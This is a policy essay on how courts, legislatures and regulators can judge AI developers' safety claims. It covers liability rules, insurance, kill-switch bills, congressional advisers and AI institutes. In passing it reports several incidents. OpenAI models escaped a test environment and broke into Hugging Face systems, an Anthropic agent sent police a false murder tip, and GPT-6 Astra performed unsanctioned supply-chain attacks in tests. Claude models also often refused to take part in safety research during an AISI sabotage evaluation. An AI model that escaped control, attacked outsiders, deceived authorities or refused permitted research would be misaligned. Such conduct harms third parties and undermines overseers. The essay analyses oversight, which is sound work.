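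### Strict liability

Under negligence law, a claimant must prove that the developer was careless, so the court must decide what a careful developer would have done. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can obscure the details of any mistake, leaving the claimant unable to prove one. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide whether the developer was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

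The idea gained support after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Porcaro argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that American law on unusually dangerous activities already offers a way to decide who pays. But in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), law professor Ryan Calo said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Strict liability would probably require new legislation.

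Companies have lobbied over such legislation. Munis (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

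The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a campaign group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Claimants wouldn't have to prove negligence or even a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

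They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which can be easy. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without looking at the underlying data, the law professor Anat Lior told Axios. Causation is much harder to prove if a gang used a model to plan one part of an attack on a power station, because the court would have to decide whether the gang would have managed with a search engine. Risk reports raise the same question about baselines. If a developer has published a model's weights, the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so the court would also need to know what a competent developer could have foreseen.

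Strict liability also leaves the developer's account unexamined. A court could order compensation without anyone learning whether the developer's tests were excellent or terrible.

### Presumptions in the EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* is less drastic. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable whether or not they were careless, but the injured person must normally prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

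Injured people often lack both access to information about a product and the ability to understand it, as lawmakers acknowledged in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that the Council of the EU adopted with the rules). Article 9 mainly addresses access. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the company to disclose relevant material it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

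This should help the first person to challenge a new kind of system, who needs only a plausible claim, without a theory of what the hidden records contain. But national law still determines how specific a request must be, so a strict national rule could make such a theory necessary again.

Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
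- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, whereas national courts often require a high degree of probability. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes proof hard. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and can also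 dispute that the difficulties are excessive.

The presumption against a company that withholds evidence works much like unravelling, the theory in which a judge reads silence as bad news. Unravelling fails if the judge couldn't have interpreted the documents, but under the presumption the company still loses by staying silent. A company could escape the presumption by keeping no records. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts treat inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design. The Directive has a narrower version, which applies when a product lacks logging that the law requires.

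The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover companies' losses, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it. Nor does it cover money that a customer loses through an AI agent's bad decisions. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves that loss with the customer. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were arguing over whether to bring them back.

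### A poisoning at home

Suppose that in January 2027 someone buys an AI system that controls the heating and ventilation in their home. One night it switches off an extractor fan while a gas heater is running, and the buyer ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. The company blames the heater.

The user has hospital records that prove the damage and an app history that shows the fan stopped at 2:10 a.m. This evidence makes the claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its logs and test results. What each side has to show depends on what happens next.

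| What happens | What the user must still show | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the logs | That the defect, which the court presumes, caused the poisoning | Prove that the system was not defective |
| The logs show that the system ignored a carbon monoxide alarm | That this was an obvious malfunction and caused the poisoning | Prove that the heater would have poisoned the user anyway |
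| The logs are complete, but no expert can tell why the fan stopped | That proof is excessively difficult, and that a defect and a causal link are likely | Dispute the difficulty, or prove another cause |

In the third case, the user might show that the heater passed an inspection a month earlier and that two other customers reported fans stopping at night. The court could then presume both the defect and the causal link. If the company calls an engineer who found a crack in the heater's flue, the court has to decide whether the crack alone would have filled the room with gas.

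The company can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, at any time from the product's release until the company gave up control of it. If this defence succeeds, the loss falls back on the user. Judging it takes a lot of expertise, because the court has to decide what the best testers in the world could have found. The recitals seem to conflict with this defence, because they would keep a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the two.

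The answer may differ between countries. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who write for companies defending such claims, report that Finland will keep excluding this defence, and that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which arguably makes the presumption easier to get. It is unclear whether the Directive allows countries to omit the word.

### Judging the rebuttal

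A heating engineer can explain a cracked flue to a judge fairly easily. But suppose the company submits simulations of 100,000 nights in which its system never switched off a needed fan, and the user's expert replies that the simulations left out old houses. The judge has to choose between two experts, just as under the ordinary rules. The presumption helps only by settling who loses if the judge can't decide.

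A judge who can't follow this kind of evidence may accept any report that looks impressive, which makes the presumption worth very little. Or the judge may reject every report, which turns the presumption into something close to strict liability. A careful developer would then gain nothing from good evidence, so the second premise would fail along with the third.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the judge's confusion now hurts the developer, which gives it a reason to explain itself clearly. They can also say that a court examining one past injury has an easier job than a regulator predicting what a model will do. Both replies seem right when the rebuttal is simple, as with the flue, but they don't help much when it consists of tests of the model, for which the court still needs a neutral expert.

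The second premise may also fail, because a company facing a €50,000 claim might let the court presume a defect and pay rather than disclose logs that would help thousands of other customers sue.

Presumptions also make some companies pay for harm they didn't cause. Suppose 100 users bring claims like the one above, each with evidence that makes it 60% likely that the AI system was responsible. A court that requires a much higher probability will reject all 100, about 60 of them wrongly, while a court that presumes responsibility will accept all 100, about 40 of them wrongly. If the company can then disprove 25 of those 40, only 15 mistakes remain. The presumption produces fewer mistakes here, but only if the company has good records and the judge can understand them. The company can also arguably better afford the remaining mistakes, since it can spread the cost over all its customers.

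Lawmakers could instead use a presumption to protect developers. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers who join a private oversight scheme should get protection from claims over users' misuse of their models, or at least a presumption that they took reasonable care. Under such a presumption, the victim would lose if the court could not tell whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the court would be relying on the private overseer's judgment.

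### Licences

Under a licensing rule, a developer has to satisfy a regulator before selling anything. This solves one problem for a regulator that can't decide between experts, because the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that, as Reason (2025) describes it, would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the US Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment.

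Licensing depends on the third premise more than liability does. A court hears about a product only after someone has been hurt, and the injury is evidence. A licensing body has to judge every application, usually without such evidence. It also can't demand strict proof, because tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the licensing body lacks the expertise to decide how much testing is enough, the developer may end up deciding.

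The cost of satisfying a regulator is also harder on small companies, since a start-up may run out of money during a year of testing that a company with billions in revenue can pay for. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, but then the rules won't cover a small company that builds something dangerous. The Directive makes a limited concession to small software companies. A manufacturer that uses their software can agree not to recover compensation from them, but an injured person can still sue either company.

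### Insurance and harms too large to compensate

The threat of having to pay compensation gives a developer no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A $200 million safeguard that halved that chance would reduce the expected damage by $500 million, so it would be worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to buy it.

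Compulsory insurance can change this. If the developer has to insure itself for $60 billion and the insurer charges the expected loss, the safeguard cuts the premium from $600 million to $300 million and pays for itself. The court or regulator only has to check that the developer has a policy. The insurer has to judge whether the safeguard works, and it loses money if it is wrong.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts, such as monitoring the company or refusing cover, outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes failed to do this because they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic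 risks, with one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally owned by them. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

Insurers would have few past catastrophes from which to calculate a price, and an insurer that underestimates the risk will reward developers for safeguards that don't work. Insurers have a good financial reason to hire experts, but the experts may not be able to estimate the risk either.

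Some harms also cause losses greater than any insurance policy would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents, caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the nuclear example to propose strict but limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance. For losses above the limit, victims would go uncompensated or depend on the government. No payment can compensate the dead, so a forum has to act before the worst harms occur.

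### Stopping a system without explaining it

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the government intervene in an AI system before knowing the cause of a problem, much as a fire officer can clear a building without knowing what is burning. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Homeland Security Department could order a developer to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so investigators could look for the cause afterwards.

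This power requires the least expertise when anyone can recognise the trigger, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. But the bill covers systems that *could* cause catastrophic harm, and officials who want to act before the harm happens still have to judge predictions about a model. A mistaken shutdown could hurt everyone who relies on the model, which is a good reason to start with milder and temporary measures.

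Officials also have to know which system to stop. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn reports that an Anthropic agent filled in visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder, and the company seems to have found out only months later, when it went back through its logs. A shutdown order also can't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

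Deciding when to switch a model back on is harder than stopping it. The developer will say it has found and fixed the fault, and will offer new tests as evidence. Officials have to judge those tests before they can lift the order. If they can't, they must either keep a possibly harmless model off the market or take the developer's word that the fault is fixed.

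## Legislatures, the public and their expert advisers

Officials and legislators who can't judge a developer's tests can ask someone who can. A member of Congress may have to vote on AI, crop insurance and warships in the same week, so legislatures have long relied on other people's technical judgment. They get it from witnesses at hearings, their own staff, permanent science offices, specialists on loan, and commissions or panels of scientists.

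Hearings are the most visible of these and probably the weakest. The witness usually knows far more than the questioner, who in Congress often has only five minutes. After Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified about data privacy, late-night comedians joked about the members' lack of basic technical knowledge, according to *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, from the think tank R Street. Staff can improve the questions by studying a witness's documents beforehand, but in *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, R Street counted 33% fewer committee staff than in 1994.

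### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that Congress had no scientific advice of its own. Committees considering a research programme often depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". A committee that hears about a new AI model only from its developer has the same problem.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policies. The office had up to 143 staff for most of its last decade and hired many outside specialists. It produced about 750 assessments and other documents, which described policy options without recommending one.

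Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Critics mainly argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget, said other agencies could do its work. Critics also called the office slow and biased.

The argument that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work looks weak in hindsight. The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, was one of the agencies Packard had in mind, but it didn't publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had produced only 16 by 2019. The complaint about speed was fairer, since some OTA reports took 18 months or more, long enough for an AI developer to replace a model several times.

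The charge of bias is harder to judge. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, praised OTA's independence but called one of its studies an attempt to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Experts from the missile programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director chose three analysts to review it. They commended the study, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the shield wouldn't work as claimed.

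A senator who knew no physics couldn't easily tell a biased study from a correct one with an unwelcome conclusion. Reviewers chosen by both parties would have been harder to dismiss.

### What Congress and the UK Parliament have now

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over much of OTA's work. *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that GAO's science team had 49 people in 2019 and expected 175 in 2025. The team had published 32 technology assessments since 2019. In 2024 it also gave more than 90 quick consultations, which can take as little as 24 hours and include help with draft laws and hearings.

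The Government Accountability Office (GAO) as a whole is shrinking. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, asked Congress to fund the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Brown also listed GAO's technology assessments, which cover subjects such as the training data and environmental effects of generative AI. None of the titles concerns a particular developer's safety claims. A committee preparing to question a company about its risk report could therefore get good background from these assessments, but would need to ask for separate help with the report itself.

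Several groups want Congress to have more technical expertise. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026). It would write the Government Accountability Office's science team into law, authorise $13.4 million a year for it and let it hire AI specialists outside the civil service rules. That autumn, representatives from both parties introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Congress could also revive the old Office of Technology Assessment just by funding it, because it never repealed the law that created the office. But money may not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that a new office will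 need members of Congress who keep bringing it questions.

Outside organisations also lend specialists to Congress. TechCongress placed 15 technologists with members and committees for 2026, according to its announcement *Where They're Serving*, and it counts nearly 140 since 2015. Before a hearing, a fellow could warn a member that the claim "the model cannot help an attacker" might only mean that the model refused to help during the tests. But a fellow usually serves one office and leaves after a fixed term, and the organisations that pay for fellowships may have interests of their own.

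The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is much smaller than OTA was. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on short fellowships write many of them. A short briefing is more likely to arrive before a vote than a report that takes 18 months, but its author can't investigate whether a company tested a model properly. Select committees, which hold inquiries and can appoint specialist advisers, are better placed to do that. Unlike the science office, they also recommend what the government should do.

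### Advisers who inform and advisers who recommend

An adviser can tell a legislature what is known, set out its options, or recommend one. Jon Peha, an engineering professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of their options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, but don't want to be told what to do.

| Adviser | What legislators get | Does the adviser recommend a choice? |
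|---|---|---|
| OTA (1972–1995) | Long assessments | No, it described options |
| GAO technology assessments | Reports on new technologies | No, they list policy options |
| GAO audits | Evaluations of federal programmes | Yes |
| UK parliamentary science office | Short briefings | No |
| US National Academies | Consensus reports from panels of experts | Usually |
| Fellow | Private advice to one office | If the member asks |

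Advisers make value judgments even when they don't recommend a policy. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, criticised the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for giving the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, although analysts have to decide which effects matter enough to study.

Suppose an adviser estimates that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 1.2%. The adviser could call this increase negligible, which already involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, or call it a 20% rise in risk, which is accurate but sounds alarming. Whether the model's benefits justify the extra risk is a political question.

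The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that value judgments enter even earlier. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts a claim has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 of 20 attempts, an adviser who fears missing a danger may report that it has the ability, while one who fears a false alarm may want to see more successes first.

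Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim. Rudner seems right in principle, but Jeffrey's advice is useful to a committee. An adviser who reports "2 successes in 20 attempts" hides less than one who reports only a pass or a fail, although the adviser still chose the task.

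The main international panels try to describe the evidence without recommending policies. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are meant to produce a "non-prescriptive" report every year. Both panels can give a small country's parliament expertise that it couldn't afford to hire, but an annual report can't cover models released after it was written.

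### The cryptographers' review

Experts can work much faster when the question is narrow. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave the US government and several independent cryptographers an unreleased Claude model's results on lattices. Lattices are the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new American encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, one of which described a new quantum attack on the lattice problems behind the standards.

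The same day, a panel of 21 cryptographers published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack has an advantage only if engineers scale up the standards in a certain way. Against the versions in use, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.

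The panel kept its recommendations separate from these findings. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Cryptographers are the right people to estimate how hard an attack would be, but the people who use the systems should have a say in how much speed to give up for extra security.

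Non-experts had some reason to be careful about the cryptographers' review panel. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee announced the panel on social media but said it was independent of the company. The panel's website didn't say how it chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority.

Other experts soon agreed with the panel. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote for a security firm the next day that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. A legislator who trusts NIST can treat its statement as some evidence, but the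 statement doesn't give the agency's reasoning. Because Anthropic had published the papers, each of these experts could check the mathematics instead of repeating the panel.

Judging a claim that a model is safe is harder for several reasons. Cryptographers agree to measure an attack by the computation it needs, but there is no agreed measure of "serious help to an attacker". The reviewers didn't need Anthropic's model or internal records, because the papers contained the whole argument, with proofs that a computer could check. Many leading experts on lattices work outside AI companies. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, while the computation an algorithm needs stays the same.

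The panel also had an easier question to answer, because it was judging one attack rather than whether anyone would ever find a better one. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon and left open whether the improvements would threaten the standards. That open question is much closer to the claim that no attacker could get serious help from a model.

### When the experts can't see the evidence

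The same week, outside cryptographers could say much less about a second set of discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December US security agencies said AI companies had told them about findings that affect some encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, and said they would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026).

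In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes how one respected programmer then tried to infer which system was weak from the algorithms that the National Security Agency (NSA) had flagged, while another expert passed on a tip from an unnamed source. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. The outsiders had plenty of skill but lacked access to the details. The companies may have been right to withhold the methods, since attackers could have used them before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But the public then had to trust the companies and the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

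### Who explains AI to the public

Most people learn about disputes like these from journalists. Before Anthropic published its papers, false claims were spreading on social media that RSA, a widely used encryption method, had been broken. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) corrected these claims and explained the resources the new attack would need by comparing them with the number of atoms in the universe, which readers can understand without knowing what a lattice is. But journalists on deadline depend on experts who will talk to them, and few would discuss the second set of discoveries.

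Campaigners and independent researchers can examine official statements more slowly. Soghoian noticed that NIST's statement named no algorithms and seemed to cover only the published lattice results, so it offered no reassurance about the secret ones. Finding that gap required careful reading and knowledge of the field, but no new mathematics.

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people several days to question experts before making recommendations. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider abortion before its 2018 referendum. Such a group couldn't check a developer's tests, but it could discuss how much risk people should accept in return for a model's benefits. Its recommendations would depend partly on who chose the experts and wrote the briefing papers. A developer could ignore them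 unless a government had promised to act on them.

Surveys suggest that many people trust neither the developers nor the officials who are supposed to oversee them. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, and the figures were similar, at 53% for the government and 55% for the companies, so the public's distrust probably doesn't come mainly from knowing too little about AI. These answers don't show whom people would believe about a particular model.

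## Regulators and government AI institutes

A regulator, unlike a citizen or parliamentary adviser, can order a developer to hand over its records. The order is of little use unless someone on the regulator's staff can tell whether the records support the developer's claims. A state body therefore needs both legal power and expertise, and it can easily have only one. The European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers over frontier developers but has only just begun to use them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for three years but can't require companies to provide them.

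A shortage of skill seems easier to fix than a lack of legal power. A regulator with money can appoint outside experts, but an institute without legal power can't make a company give it access, however many experts it hires. Still, a regulator needs some expertise to know what access to order. Regulators also struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, as von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila.

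| Body | What it can compel | Who assesses the material |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to the model for testing | Its own staff, or outside experts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Its own researchers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Its own staff |
| California, under SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | The law sets up no technical check |
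| New York, under the RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration of developers | The law sets up no technical check |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Evidence before sale, reports of problems afterwards | Its own reviewers, with advisory committees |

### The AI Office and the two institutes

The AI Act gives the AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can warn the office about a model that may pose a risk across the EU, and the Commission can choose panel members when it wants outside experts to test a model. This is a sensible way to give expertise to a body that already has power, although the office's staff still have to decide when to call in the experts and what to do about their findings. It is too early to judge how well the office uses its new power to test models.

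AISI opened in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and with attracting top specialists despite paying less than the private sector. AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this arrangement has come under threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but hoped to help industry agree on practices that could later inform formal standards.

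The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It appears to have been renamed, as AISI now lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. American testing is also voluntary. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

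### California and New York

American states have made some reporting compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The law relies on developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the developers' claims.

The law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as both stood in January 2026, and found no mechanism in either for independently checking developers' reports. Both laws require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Neither requires the test data behind the summaries, without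 which an official will rarely be able to tell whether a summary is false.

The California and New York laws differ in ways that affect what officials find out. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, though both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires large developers to register and renew every two years, while California leaves officials to work out which companies its law covers. Of the two, only California's law protects employees who report dangers.

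California sends these reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York gave the work to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Neither agency was set up to test AI models, so both will have to hire or borrow people who can, in stiff competition with AI developers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office, while two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Illinois will instead rely on private auditors, whom large developers must hire every year from 2028.

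### How the FDA combines power and skill

Before selling an AI medical device, a company must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety and effectiveness that any qualified reviewer could assess, according to Rost. For some devices, the company can show that its product is much like one already on sale, but a new or high-risk device needs a fuller review. Advisory committees discuss difficult questions in public. After a device goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of problems in a database and can change the labelling, order a recall or withdraw permission to sell.

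The FDA also lets a software maker submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make after approval, so reviewers can judge them in advance. No frontier developer has to submit such a plan for its models, and developers largely decide for themselves which changes are big enough to report.

The comparison makes the FDA look slightly better than it should, because the FDA has mostly judged products that are easier to evaluate. About three-quarters of the AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 were for radiology, where reviewers can compare a program's reading of a scan with a confirmed diagnosis. It had authorised no generative AI devices. A general-purpose model has no single task and no confirmed diagnosis to compare it with, so even the FDA's reviewers might struggle to evaluate one.

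Drug companies' fees pay for a significant part of the agency's drug reviews, and von Knebel links this funding to faster approvals but also to more safety withdrawals after approval. Similar fees from AI companies could pay for the AI specialists that governments can't otherwise afford, but they would make the regulator depend on the companies it regulates.

### Models that never leave the company

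Drug companies have to show the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing, but most duties on AI developers begin when they release a model. A developer can use a model extensively without releasing it, for example to write software, run experiments or help design the next model. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment.

Internal models can be riskier than public ones. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. Staff may also allow a model to change the company's code or start training other models. Regulators can learn about a public model from customer complaints and outside researchers' tests, but for an internal model they have only the company's reports.

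Before a regulator can demand records, it has to establish that the law covers the company and its model. That requires facts such as how much computing power went into training, which are in the records it can't yet demand. Under Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing bill, the Energy Department could request code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company that kept its system in-house could therefore ignore the duty to cooperate for years, and outsiders might not notice unless an employee spoke up.

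Suppose a company in California finishes a powerful model in January and uses it only for its own research. New York's register may list the company but not the model. Both state laws require the company to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word, so the company can say that it is still experimenting. Throughout February, its engineers adjust the model every day and connect it to more of the company's systems. The company doesn't have to make a new disclosure for any of these changes if its own criteria treat each one as minor. The next quarterly summary may mention the model, but the description will already be somewhat out of date.

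The EU AI Act is less clear. It covers systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", and one recital treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in internal use. They also say that regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the EU's Code of Practice requires detailed reports only for models on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if the recital puts an internal model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. A model that runs only in California, for staff there, may fall outside the Act.

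Governments could narrow this gap by registering models as well as companies. Developers would report each model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as SB 53's threshold, and say what they were using it for. Officials wouldn't need much technical skill to run the register. But it would miss companies that lied or that greatly improved an old model without another large training run. Resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants, would catch more of these cases if they understood what they saw.

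### National authorities in the EU

The AI Office deals with general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems in the EU. Every member state must also offer at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new system under an authority's guidance. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) reports that national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, depending on the country.

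They based this judgment on their experience of offering assessment services to companies, not on a survey of the authorities. Their main aim was to design software that helps officials, companies and testers work together, and their trials of it offer some indirect support for the judgment. When they described an early version to ten people at a conference, only the technical ones really understood it. After a later demonstration, which included a workshop with 60 participants from national authorities and European testing programmes, the main complaint was that the tool still catered too much to technical users.

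Landa-Oregi and colleagues conclude that the central problem in a sandbox is a lack of shared understanding, more than a lack of information. Identifying objects with 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to spot pedestrians. A tester can measure the accuracy, but an official who knows the law and the road is better placed to judge whether it is enough. This is a fair way to divide the work, but it doesn't help much when an official has to decide whether the tester measured the right thing.

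Running a sandbox could teach officials to do that. But von Knebel warns that a programme can cost six-figure sums, and that what officials learn may not last beyond it. Uneven skill between countries may also lead companies to pick the one with the least demanding sandbox, a danger the European Parliament has raised.

### What an institute can offer other forums

Countries could instead share a few strong institutes. An institute helps a court or parliament most by running its own tests of a developer's models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders while solving a hacking exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A committee with no engineers can ask OpenAI's witness to respond to that finding.

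Institutes also publish methods that other testers can reuse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models, one of them not yet released, often refused to take part in the research. Publishing these details makes readers less likely to take "no confirmed sabotage" as proof that the models were reliable assistants.

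Smaller countries can use some of this work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how a network of ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, completed its first shared guidance on testing in July 2026. Such guidance can help a new institute avoid known errors, but it can't replace experience of testing or access to a model that a company has shared only with the UK or US government.

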